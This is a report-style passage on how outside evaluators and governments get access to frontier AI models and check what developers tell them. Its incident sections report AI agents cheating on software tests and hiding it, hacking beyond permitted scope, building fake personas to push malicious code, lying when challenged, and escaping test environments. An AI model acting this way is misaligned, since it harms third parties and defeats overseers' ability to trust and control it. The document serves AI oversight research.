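A provider that recognises the test questions can also send them to the genuine model and everything else to the cheaper one. Fixed questions, such as a request to pick a colour repeated 50 times, seem especially easy to recognise. A tester can hide them among ordinary requests, but this makes the test more expensive.

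All these tests need a trusted copy of the model, which is the greatest difficulty for anyone overseeing a developer. Gao and colleagues had Meta's published weights, and TokenRhythm also used open-weight models. For closed models, Miao and colleagues took their reference answers from the developer's official API. This is reasonable for auditing resellers, but it assumes that the developer is honest.

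Resellers need auditing. Zhang and colleagues found 17 unofficial services that resold access to well-known models and had supplied data for 187 academic papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of the services, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through the official API and about 37 percent through the resellers. Testers who use a reseller because they can't afford the official API, or can't access it from where they are, may therefore publish results about the wrong model.

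A tester without a trusted copy of the model can still find out whether a developer's API has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method for finding "border inputs", prompts on which a tiny change to the model can greatly alter its output. Repeating these prompts over time reveals changes at about a thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that uses only text output. An evaluator could collect answers during a pre-release test and repeat the prompts on the public product. Matching answers would be good evidence that the company released the model it submitted, but a mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the company may only have changed a filter or the system prompt. Stronger assurance would need cryptographic or hardware proof of which model answered, and the developer would have to agree to provide it.

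### Llama 4 on LMArena

In a well-known case from April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models, the model it had submitted for testing was different from the one it released. Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. That score put Maverick in second place.

The model on LMArena was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. Meta's announcement mentioned this, but not prominently, and many readers assumed the score belonged to the model they could download. People who ran the downloaded model noticed it wrote quite differently from the arena version, which gave long, chatty answers full of emojis.

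LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could see the difference. It said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it changed its own submission rules. It then added the downloadable model to the site, where it ranked about 32nd. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions.

The two versions wrote so differently that nobody needed a statistical test to tell them apart. But outsiders could make the comparison only because Meta had published the weights of one of them. If both had been closed, LMArena would have had to rely on Meta for a version that matched the public product. A developer that wanted to hide a difference would also probably choose one less obvious than frequent emojis.

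### One answer for auditors, another for users

Some laws give auditors their own interface, separate from the one the public uses. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) shows why this is risky. The paper is about fairwashing, in which a company makes a biased system look fair. It covers systems that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to interview a job applicant.

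The company knows which questions the auditor has asked and which measure of fairness the auditor will use. It can send its system's real answers if they pass, or look for a set of answers that would pass and send those instead. The auditor therefore sees only answers that a fair system could have given. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the company can answer them in the same way.

The paper's simulation of this used a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model gave women a favourable prediction only 24 percent as often as men, below the 80 percent that US employment guidelines use as a rule of thumb. The simulated company changed some of the women's unfavourable predictions to favourable ones on the auditor's interface. Once it had changed about 32 percent of them, an auditor who saw only that interface would have passed the system.

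An auditor can detect the deception by comparing the API's answers with those from a second source, most obviously the interface ordinary users see. Researchers found discrepancies of this kind when they compared TikTok's official API with its public interface during the 2024 European elections.

Data from the auditor's interface and the public one rarely match perfectly, even when the company is honest. In the simulation, the auditor's interface had a field for gender and the public one had only names, so the auditor guessed gender from first names and was right 94.2 percent of the time. Wrong guesses cause some mismatches, so the auditor should suspect manipulation only if there are more than wrong guesses would produce. Cross-checking 127 of 750 queries was enough to detect the deception 70 percent of the time.

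The method works only if the company cannot recognise the auditor on the public interface and does not supply the expected mismatch rate for honest answers. If the company supplied it, it could overstate the rate and hide its changes within the expected error.

This method needs some adjustment for chatbots, which may answer the same question differently each time. A single mismatch therefore means little, and the auditor would have to compare whole samples, as in the tests described earlier. The method also can't be used on a model that has no public users yet or that a company uses only internally. After release, though, an evaluator could send some of its questions from ordinary accounts that the developer doesn't know are the evaluator's. This would be fairly cheap, and the possibility might discourage a company from giving evaluators special treatment.

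### Keeping the questions secret

A developer that has seen the test questions may train a model on them, even by accident if the questions end up in a large training dataset. It could also try several checkpoints on the test and release the one that happens to score best.

The best-known dispute over this kind of testing concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research group, introduced it in November 2024 and had help from more than 60 mathematicians in writing it. That December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2 percent. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, and some contributors said they hadn't known.

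OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said that its contract had kept it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check, and a verbal promise gave them little basis for holding the company accountable.

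In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 itself and got a score of about 10 percent. This didn't show that the earlier figure was false, because OpenAI had used more computing power per problem, Epoch had used a newer version of the problem set, and the released o3 was not the same model as the one from December.

Withholding the solutions, as Epoch planned to do, prevents a developer from training on them. But the tester still has to send the questions to the API, and a developer that keeps them can pay its own experts to solve them. Any question sent to a closed model therefore stays secret only as long as the developer honours its promise. Testers can write new questions for each model, but good ones are expensive, and scores on different questions are hard to compare.

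### METR's tests of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, through an API with a good deal of cooperation from OpenAI. According to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, OpenAI gave METR full reasoning traces and background information, and OpenAI's lawyers reviewed the report. The main result was a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR also judged that the model did not pose catastrophic risks through the routes METR considered, such as sabotaging its own evaluations.

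Some of METR's conclusions depended on facts that no API test could establish. For example, the chain of thought is a good guide to a model's intentions only if the developer has not trained the model to make its reasoning look harmless. OpenAI gave METR written assurances on points that METR could not check. In one, according to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI attested that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings.

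An assurance like this is weak as independent evidence, because METR could not have detected a false one. It still has some value, because a specific written statement is harder to explain away later than a vague impression, and employees who know it is false can say so. Readers can also see which conclusions rest on testing and which on the company's word.

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a similar arrangement in June 2026, using an API to access the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. OpenAI also gave METR the raw chain of thought and updated answers to a questionnaire about key claims. If, as its name suggests, the railfree version lacks the usual safeguards, testing it largely avoids the problem of filters. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication.

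The result was hard to use for a different reason, the model's cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other publicly tested model. It exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a time horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

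Better access helps an evaluator find these attempts, since a program that only checks the final answer can score a successful cheat as an ordinary success. An evaluator without the raw reasoning might have missed more of the cheating and reported a higher score with too much confidence. Better access would not have settled how METR should count the attempts, however.

### How much access is enough?

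Charnock and colleagues found that developers and evaluators had no common way to describe how much access a test involved. They proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which they think correspond to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU code of practice.

AL1 is black-box access that goes beyond what an ordinary customer gets. AL2 adds fine-tuning, which is further training on the tester's own data, and log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible token. AL3 adds white-box access to activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer.

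| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers and raw chain of thought; several checkpoints; a version without safety training; filters that the tester can switch off | Standing instructions; broad description of training data; statements about internal tests; details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | AL1, plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and the filters' responses | AL1, plus detailed methods of internal tests and settings used in the product | At least 20 business days |
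| AL3 | AL2, plus activations and full access to filters | AL2, plus detailed contents of training data and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

In January 2026 the authors judged that developers could clearly achieve AL2, and they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. Even at AL3, the reports on internal tests come from the developer.

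How much more access helps also depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far a tester could make up for limited access with more data (queries to the model) or more computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, varying access, data and computing power.

Access to a model's inner workings barely helped auditors estimate whether it treats two groups differently. It reduced their average error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for auditors of moderate size or larger. The unfairness is in the model's answers, so a tester mainly needs enough of them.

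The auditors also tried to detect manipulation, in which a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to some other input. They were scored on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's final prediction, they scored about 0.5 regardless of how many queries or how much computing power they had. Seeing the raw number behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. This agrees with Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' argument that an auditor who sees only the answers a company chooses to give cannot catch a well-made deception.

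The third task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts but no view of the model's hidden layers scored 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 on 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. More data could therefore make up for much of the missing access, but not quite all of it. Even with the fullest access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when the auditor was tested on kinds of lies it hadn't trained on, and for some of these kinds, more access lowered the score.

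I would not carry these numbers over to frontier models.

The first two tasks used very small models with five inputs each, and the researchers controlled everything, so the hidden-layer activations were genuine. A developer that supplies activations through an API could in principle falsify them, just as it could falsify the model's answers. Goyal and colleagues argue that this is harder than faking a single answer, because the fake activations would have to be consistent across many layers.

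### Developers' reasons, and a safe harbour for testers

Developers have real reasons to limit what an API reveals. In 2024, researchers showed that they could use outputs such as log-probabilities to work out hidden details of commercial models, including the size of some internal layers. Cai and colleagues report that several major providers then removed or restricted the features involved. This protected trade secrets but also made the providers harder to audit, because log-probabilities are among the best tools for checking which model is answering, at least when the tester has a trusted copy.

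Access can also be misused. A version of the model without safety training will attempt dangerous tasks, which makes it useful to both evaluators and criminals. Even ordinary API access can help outsiders extract training data or train a rival model on the answers. Evaluators who work with several companies might carry know-how from one to another, and supervising them takes staff time.

Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks. An API can offer deeper access while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Accounts can expire automatically and keep a record of what the tester did, which the developer can also use to watch the tester.

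These arrangements are for evaluators whom a developer has chosen. Independent researchers usually have only an ordinary account, and the terms of service often forbid trying to bypass a model's safeguards, as many safety tests do. For example, the image company Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who was showing that its model could reproduce stills from well-known films.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues, including Southen, proposed a legal and technical safe harbour for such work. In the legal part, companies would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. In the technical part, companies would promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, and an outside body, such as a university, could help decide who qualifies. Software companies have made similar promises to security researchers for years.

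The main objection to the proposal is that a malicious user could claim to be a researcher. Screening applicants in advance would reduce this risk, but a developer that did the screening alone could turn away its critics. The developer would also still control the rest of the API, including which model answers.

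## Government institutes that test companies' models

Some governments test frontier models themselves. A government can pass laws, buy computers and pay a testing team for years, so it might avoid the dependence on companies that limits a nonprofit with an API account. The best-known government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Commission's AI Office, which has the clearest legal power of the three to make a company give it access.

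| | UK institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements, plus pressure from the White House | The EU's AI Act, with fines since August 2026 |
| Where closed models run | Developer's servers | Developer's servers | Developer's servers, unless the Commission obtains other technical access |
| Computing power | Priority use of public supercomputers | No clear public figure; runs open-weight models on servers it chooses | No clear public figure; can appoint outside experts |
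| Publication | Own reports; company agreements mostly private | Own reports; needs no permission for open-weight models | Own findings, but must protect trade secrets |
| Government's other dealings | Partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Defence contracts with leading developers | Commission uses Microsoft's office software |

### Britain's voluntary access

Companies voluntarily let the UK institute, which is not a regulator, test their models before release, and they give it more access than ordinary customers get. For example, it can switch off the developers' filters for its hacking tests. It has also asked for versions of models without safety training, the ability to fine-tune models, and regular talks with the companies' own testers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute's pre-release tests with finding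 dozens of vulnerabilities.

AISI runs the test environment on its own machines, but closed models run on servers that their developers control. AISI can run open-weight models on British public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has more than 5,000 Nvidia chips, but it can't run Claude or GPT there because the companies keep the weights. In its tests of open-weight models, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent Chinese models, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

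In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. The institute regained access after 17 days. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called this the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The British government funds the institute, not AI companies, but that did not protect it from pressure by the companies' home government.

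In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls on Parliament to act and lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British AI policy. It also warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or act when their safety assessment differs from the government's. But it notes that most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach. Parliament could make government access a condition of selling a model in Britain, though a company might then release it there late or not at all.

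For now the government relies on persuasion. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked companies on November 30 to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. It also mentions £500 million of new money, to be shared among the institute's testing, cyber defence, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

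The British government also wants other things from these companies. In 2025 it signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered the use of AI in public services, and the institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. A minister who wants a company to build a data centre has a reason to avoid a dispute with it. There is no public evidence that this has softened the institute's findings, but outsiders can't see the terms on which it tests. In 2024 the institute published some early results with colours in place of the models' names.

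### The request not to log

The UK institute has asked companies for non-logging guarantees, promises not to record the questions it sends or the answers it gets. API providers normally keep these records for a time, partly to catch people who misuse the model.

As with FrontierMath, a developer that keeps the questions could train its next model on them. A government also has to protect questions about biological weapons, because they may draw on sensitive knowledge, and even harmless-looking ones could reveal which routes to a weapon most worry its experts. A company could also train its model to refuse those questions and few others, which would make the model look safer on the next test than it is.

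Even if a developer guarantees that it will delete an institute's test questions, the institute can't confirm that every copy is gone, because the developer's server has to read the questions to answer them. The institute could look for signs of a leak by writing two similar sets of questions and sending only one to the API. If a later model did much better on the set the developer had seen, the institute would have grounds for suspicion. But this would detect only training on the questions, not an employee reading them.

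Not logging a test also makes it less safe, because a developer without a record can't notice when its model does something dangerous. That leaves only the tester to monitor the model, and if the filters are off too, safety depends heavily on how well the tester does this.

### The UK institute's 2026 incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute's own tests went wrong in July 2026. The tests used two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to break in and find a protected piece of data. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. The institute had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a real attacker would.

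In 10 of the attempts, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came in a single attempt, so Mythos 5's must have come in the other nine, about one in five of its 43 attempts.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It created fake people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that when another user called the code malicious, the model denied it, then replaced the hidden payload with a new one and claimed it had fixed an accident. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

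The institute accepted part of the blame. In some attempts, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the permitted scope. No one had specifically told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, either. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and it noticed the activity only on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped all the attempts within an hour.

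The institute had run the agents in its own research environment, so it held the main records. Overseers usually depend on developers for information, but here the developers needed the institute to tell them what their models had done. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the institute informed it on August 3, six days after discovering the activity. OpenAI's description of what GPT-5.6 Sol did relies on the institute's findings and mentions no earlier warning from OpenAI's own systems.

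The institute could not easily have hidden the worst case, because GitHub had its own records of the accounts and the code, and some GitHub users had seen the public exchange. The institute later worked with GitHub to delete what the agents had left behind, which protected users but also removed some evidence that outsiders could have checked.

The institute did most of the reviewing itself. It searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews. It also planned an independent review by METR, but had not settled the scope when it published its report. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the new internet controls and live monitoring that the institute introduced with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, another government body. The institute had paused its riskiest hacking tests,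 and by October 1 it could resume most of its work.

The institute's staff also investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model in simulated copies of the original test. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. AISI (2026) notes that Anthropic carried out a separate analysis. Both accounts of the model's behaviour therefore come from organisations involved in the incident, since AISI's test settings contributed to it and Anthropic made the model.

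Outsiders could still criticise the institute because it had published so much about its set-up. The programmer Willison (2026) was surprised that it had run the agents without any network sandboxing, and thought the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" given that the filters were off as well. But readers do not have all the evidence. A diagram that Willison reproduces from the technical report gives some of the model's reasoning only in summary, and iTnews points out that the institute did not name the other five models.

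### CAISI and DeepSeek's open weights

CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release, and it kept the voluntary approach under its new name. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release for skills in biology, hacking and software development. Each institute ran its own tests, then compared findings with the other. Agreement between them made an error by either one less likely, but both tested "a version" of o1 that OpenAI had supplied.

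Companies may find it hard to refuse a request from the US government even when no law requires them to comply. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two of the most capable American models were offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the government. A developer that saw this has a strong reason to cooperate with CAISI.

The US government is also a customer of AI companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and in early 2026 it had a public dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. CAISI belongs to a different department, but readers of its reports might reasonably wonder whether such dealings affect what it tests or publishes.

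For an evaluation published in September 2025, CAISI downloaded the weights of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and ran the models on servers it chose, so it did not need the company's cooperation. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also about 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their task.

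Because the model was open-weight, CAISI knew exactly which version it was testing, and the developer could not see the questions or filter the answers. Testing a closed model through the developer's API offers neither assurance. Anyone who doubted the findings could also download the same weights and try to reproduce the results.

CAISI had an interest in the outcome. The Commerce Department presented the evaluation as evidence of American superiority over a foreign rival. A sceptical reader doesn't have to trust CAISI's motives if a university in another country can repeat the tests.

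The comparison with American models was weaker because some of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, were closed, so CAISI depended on their developers or cloud partners to serve them. Those services may also have included filters that the downloaded DeepSeek models lacked, which could account for part of the gap. The DeepSeek results apply only to the published weights. They don't show how DeepSeek's own app behaves, what data the company trained on, or what unreleased models it has.

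### What the European Commission can compel

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. The Commission can demand documents and information from the developer. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

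The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers* (2026), the Commission can restrict a model's sale and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine developers for refusing access or providing incomplete or misleading information.

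Developers can demonstrate that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Appropriate can mean "best practice," "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes." Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice. They suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, and that white-box access suits a model with a sudden jump in abilities. A company could argue that almost any release is a minor update. The outside evaluators also work under arrangements with the developer, whereas experts appointed by the Commission would not.

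The Commission's powers may soon get their first big test. On December 4, 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Commission had already asked them how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the act's exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a model on sale but not the tests during which the hacks happened.

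The European Commission uses Microsoft 365 for office work, so if it investigated OpenAI, it would be using software from one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. This probably gives Microsoft little influence over an AI investigation. The AI Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, so the public may see less of the evidence than investigators do.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

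A government can also get evidence through a court. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

If the case goes ahead, it will enter discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other. California could ask for logs, transcripts and internal messages, and question engineers under oath. OpenAI would have to preserve relevant records, and a judge could punish it for destroying them. Discovery can reveal a lot, as when Musk's lawsuit made public the depositions and screenshots about the 2023 board that OpenAI's published summary of the WilmerHale review had left out. California's lawyers also don't need OpenAI to invite them back, so they have less reason than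 METR to soften what they say.

Discovery has limits as a form of oversight. It starts only after something has gone wrong, and it can take years. OpenAI's own staff and lawyers would probably do most of the searching, though California could challenge their methods and ask for an outside expert to examine the systems. The judge may also keep trade secrets out of public view, and a settlement could end the case before much evidence comes out.

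California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Because developers write both the frameworks and the incident reports, the state still needs a way to check them. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

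### Which countries can evaluate AI independently

Most countries have neither Europe's legal powers nor Britain's relationships with developers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studies who controls evaluations in practice. It separates design authority (control over what to test and how to score it) from infrastructure authority (control over the computers, data, funding and access to models). It also considers the terms of access, whether the resources are good enough for the purpose, and how freely the evaluator can act.

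Adan and colleagues first rated the independence of 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. In several, African researchers designed the tests but relied on outside companies for computing power or API credits, and none of these projects achieved more than partial independence. Only two projects rated high, and the teams behind them, the Ugandan group Sunbird AI and a South African university team, controlled their infrastructure as well as the test design. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests.

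Money was not always the obstacle. Sunbird's study needed only about 20 hours of computing on a high-end chip, which a foundation grant paid for. A Spanish-led study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer-grade chip, but no African institution designed the study or did the analysis.

Adan and colleagues looked at three joint exercises by an international network of ten government institutes. The institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In a multilingual exercise, Kenya's institute, the only African member, annotated answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the later exercise on AI agents, it wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, but the lead institute ran them and supplied the scoring method. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to notice its mistakes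 had little control over the scoring.

National wealth doesn't fully explain these roles. Canada, like Kenya, has no record of running a model in any of the three exercises. The EU AI Office ran tests that others had designed. The published records don't show whether Canada or the EU AI Office chose its role.

Running a model also gives an institute less control than the comparison might suggest. Britain helped lead these exercises but still lost access to new American models for 17 days in 2026. Adan and colleagues say an evaluator has infrastructure authority over the African projects' resources only if a provider can't withdraw them at will. An institute that reaches a closed model through a voluntary agreement would fail that test.

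### Does legal power cure technical dependence?

Legal power helps most when a company refuses access or threatens to withdraw it. A regulator that can fine the company doesn't have to worry about losing future access, so it has less reason to censor itself.

If the Commission demands access to a model and the company provides it through an API, the company still controls which checkpoint the API serves and which logs it hands over. It could therefore select or alter evidence in much the same ways as it could with a nonprofit, though the consequences of being caught would be worse.

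The size of the fine matters less if the chance of detection is small. If a company has only a 1 percent chance of being caught, a €600 million fine amounts to an expected penalty of €6 million, which might be less than the cost of delaying a model. The deterrent is probably stronger than this, because several employees would usually know about a deception and any of them could report it. Even so, the fine can't have its full effect unless the regulator has technical ways to detect false evidence.

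DeepSeek is the clearest example of access to a model mattering more than legal power over its developer. CAISI had no authority over DeepSeek and no help from it, but because the model was open-weight, CAISI could be more certain which model it was testing than the Commission would be with a closed model behind an API. The UK institute also has no power to compel companies, yet it has been able to switch off filters that a company might fight in court to keep on.

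The law could do more if regulators used it to require companies to keep logs that outsiders can verify, or to provide a fixed copy of a model's weights for testing on public machines. The AI Act's reference to other technical means might be broad enough to cover providing weights, though developers would surely contest that. They would have a serious argument, because a government computer that held several companies' weights would attract thieves, and the UK institute took three days to notice what agents were doing from its own systems.

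## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A developer that will not send its weights or internal records to an outside computer can let outsiders examine them on its own premises. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR went from reviewing Anthropic's documents about itself to working in Anthropic's offices, and OpenAI agreed to host staff from four organisations. These embedded evaluators can study things they could not see through an API, such as how a company monitors the agents it uses internally, but they rely on the company for nearly everything they work with.

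### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It asked METR to check the argument. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report and a draft critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR listed the assumptions its conclusions would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm them. It also asked whether training might have made the model's reasoning harder to monitor, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

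The exchange improved Anthropic's report. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor issues, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. METR also compared the public version of the report with the original, found the redactions small and justified, and got Anthropic to add some details about how its models differed. METR agreed that the risk was low.

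METR acknowledged that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. It also couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, so outsiders who might have recognised a false answer never saw them.

METR (2026) was more critical when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR's updated review, the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no." METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion for two reasons that a reviewer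 with only Anthropic's documents would not have had: it had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research since its release.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR (2025) also planned to assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results for the industry. The first such assessment was the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

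METR examined whether AI companies' agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could silently leave the pilot at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding. Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions,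 and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details had been removed without mention.

METR also described its self-censorship. Because it needs good relationships with companies, it offered them the silent exit and was fairly slow to contest redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. Leaving out weak claims only when they are unflattering makes a report more favorable than the evidence warrants. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a regulator or a customer might have wanted to know which of the four monitored its agents worst. It stood by its conclusions and called for clearer disclosure standards in future assessments.

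METR also used findings from an exercise inside Anthropic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This kind of test requires less trust in the company than a questionnaire does, because if the evaluator gets past a monitor, the company can hardly deny the weakness, whatever it has claimed in its documents. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the company chose which monitors the evaluator could attack and may have chosen the strongest.

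### Anthropic's terms for METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Anthropic describes it, the companies that signed pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, but a company could do that and still show them very little.

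Anthropic announced its arrangement with six METR employees on October 15. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the main terms. The team has company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams have. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks.

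METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms are much better than those of the earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which Anthropic could veto.

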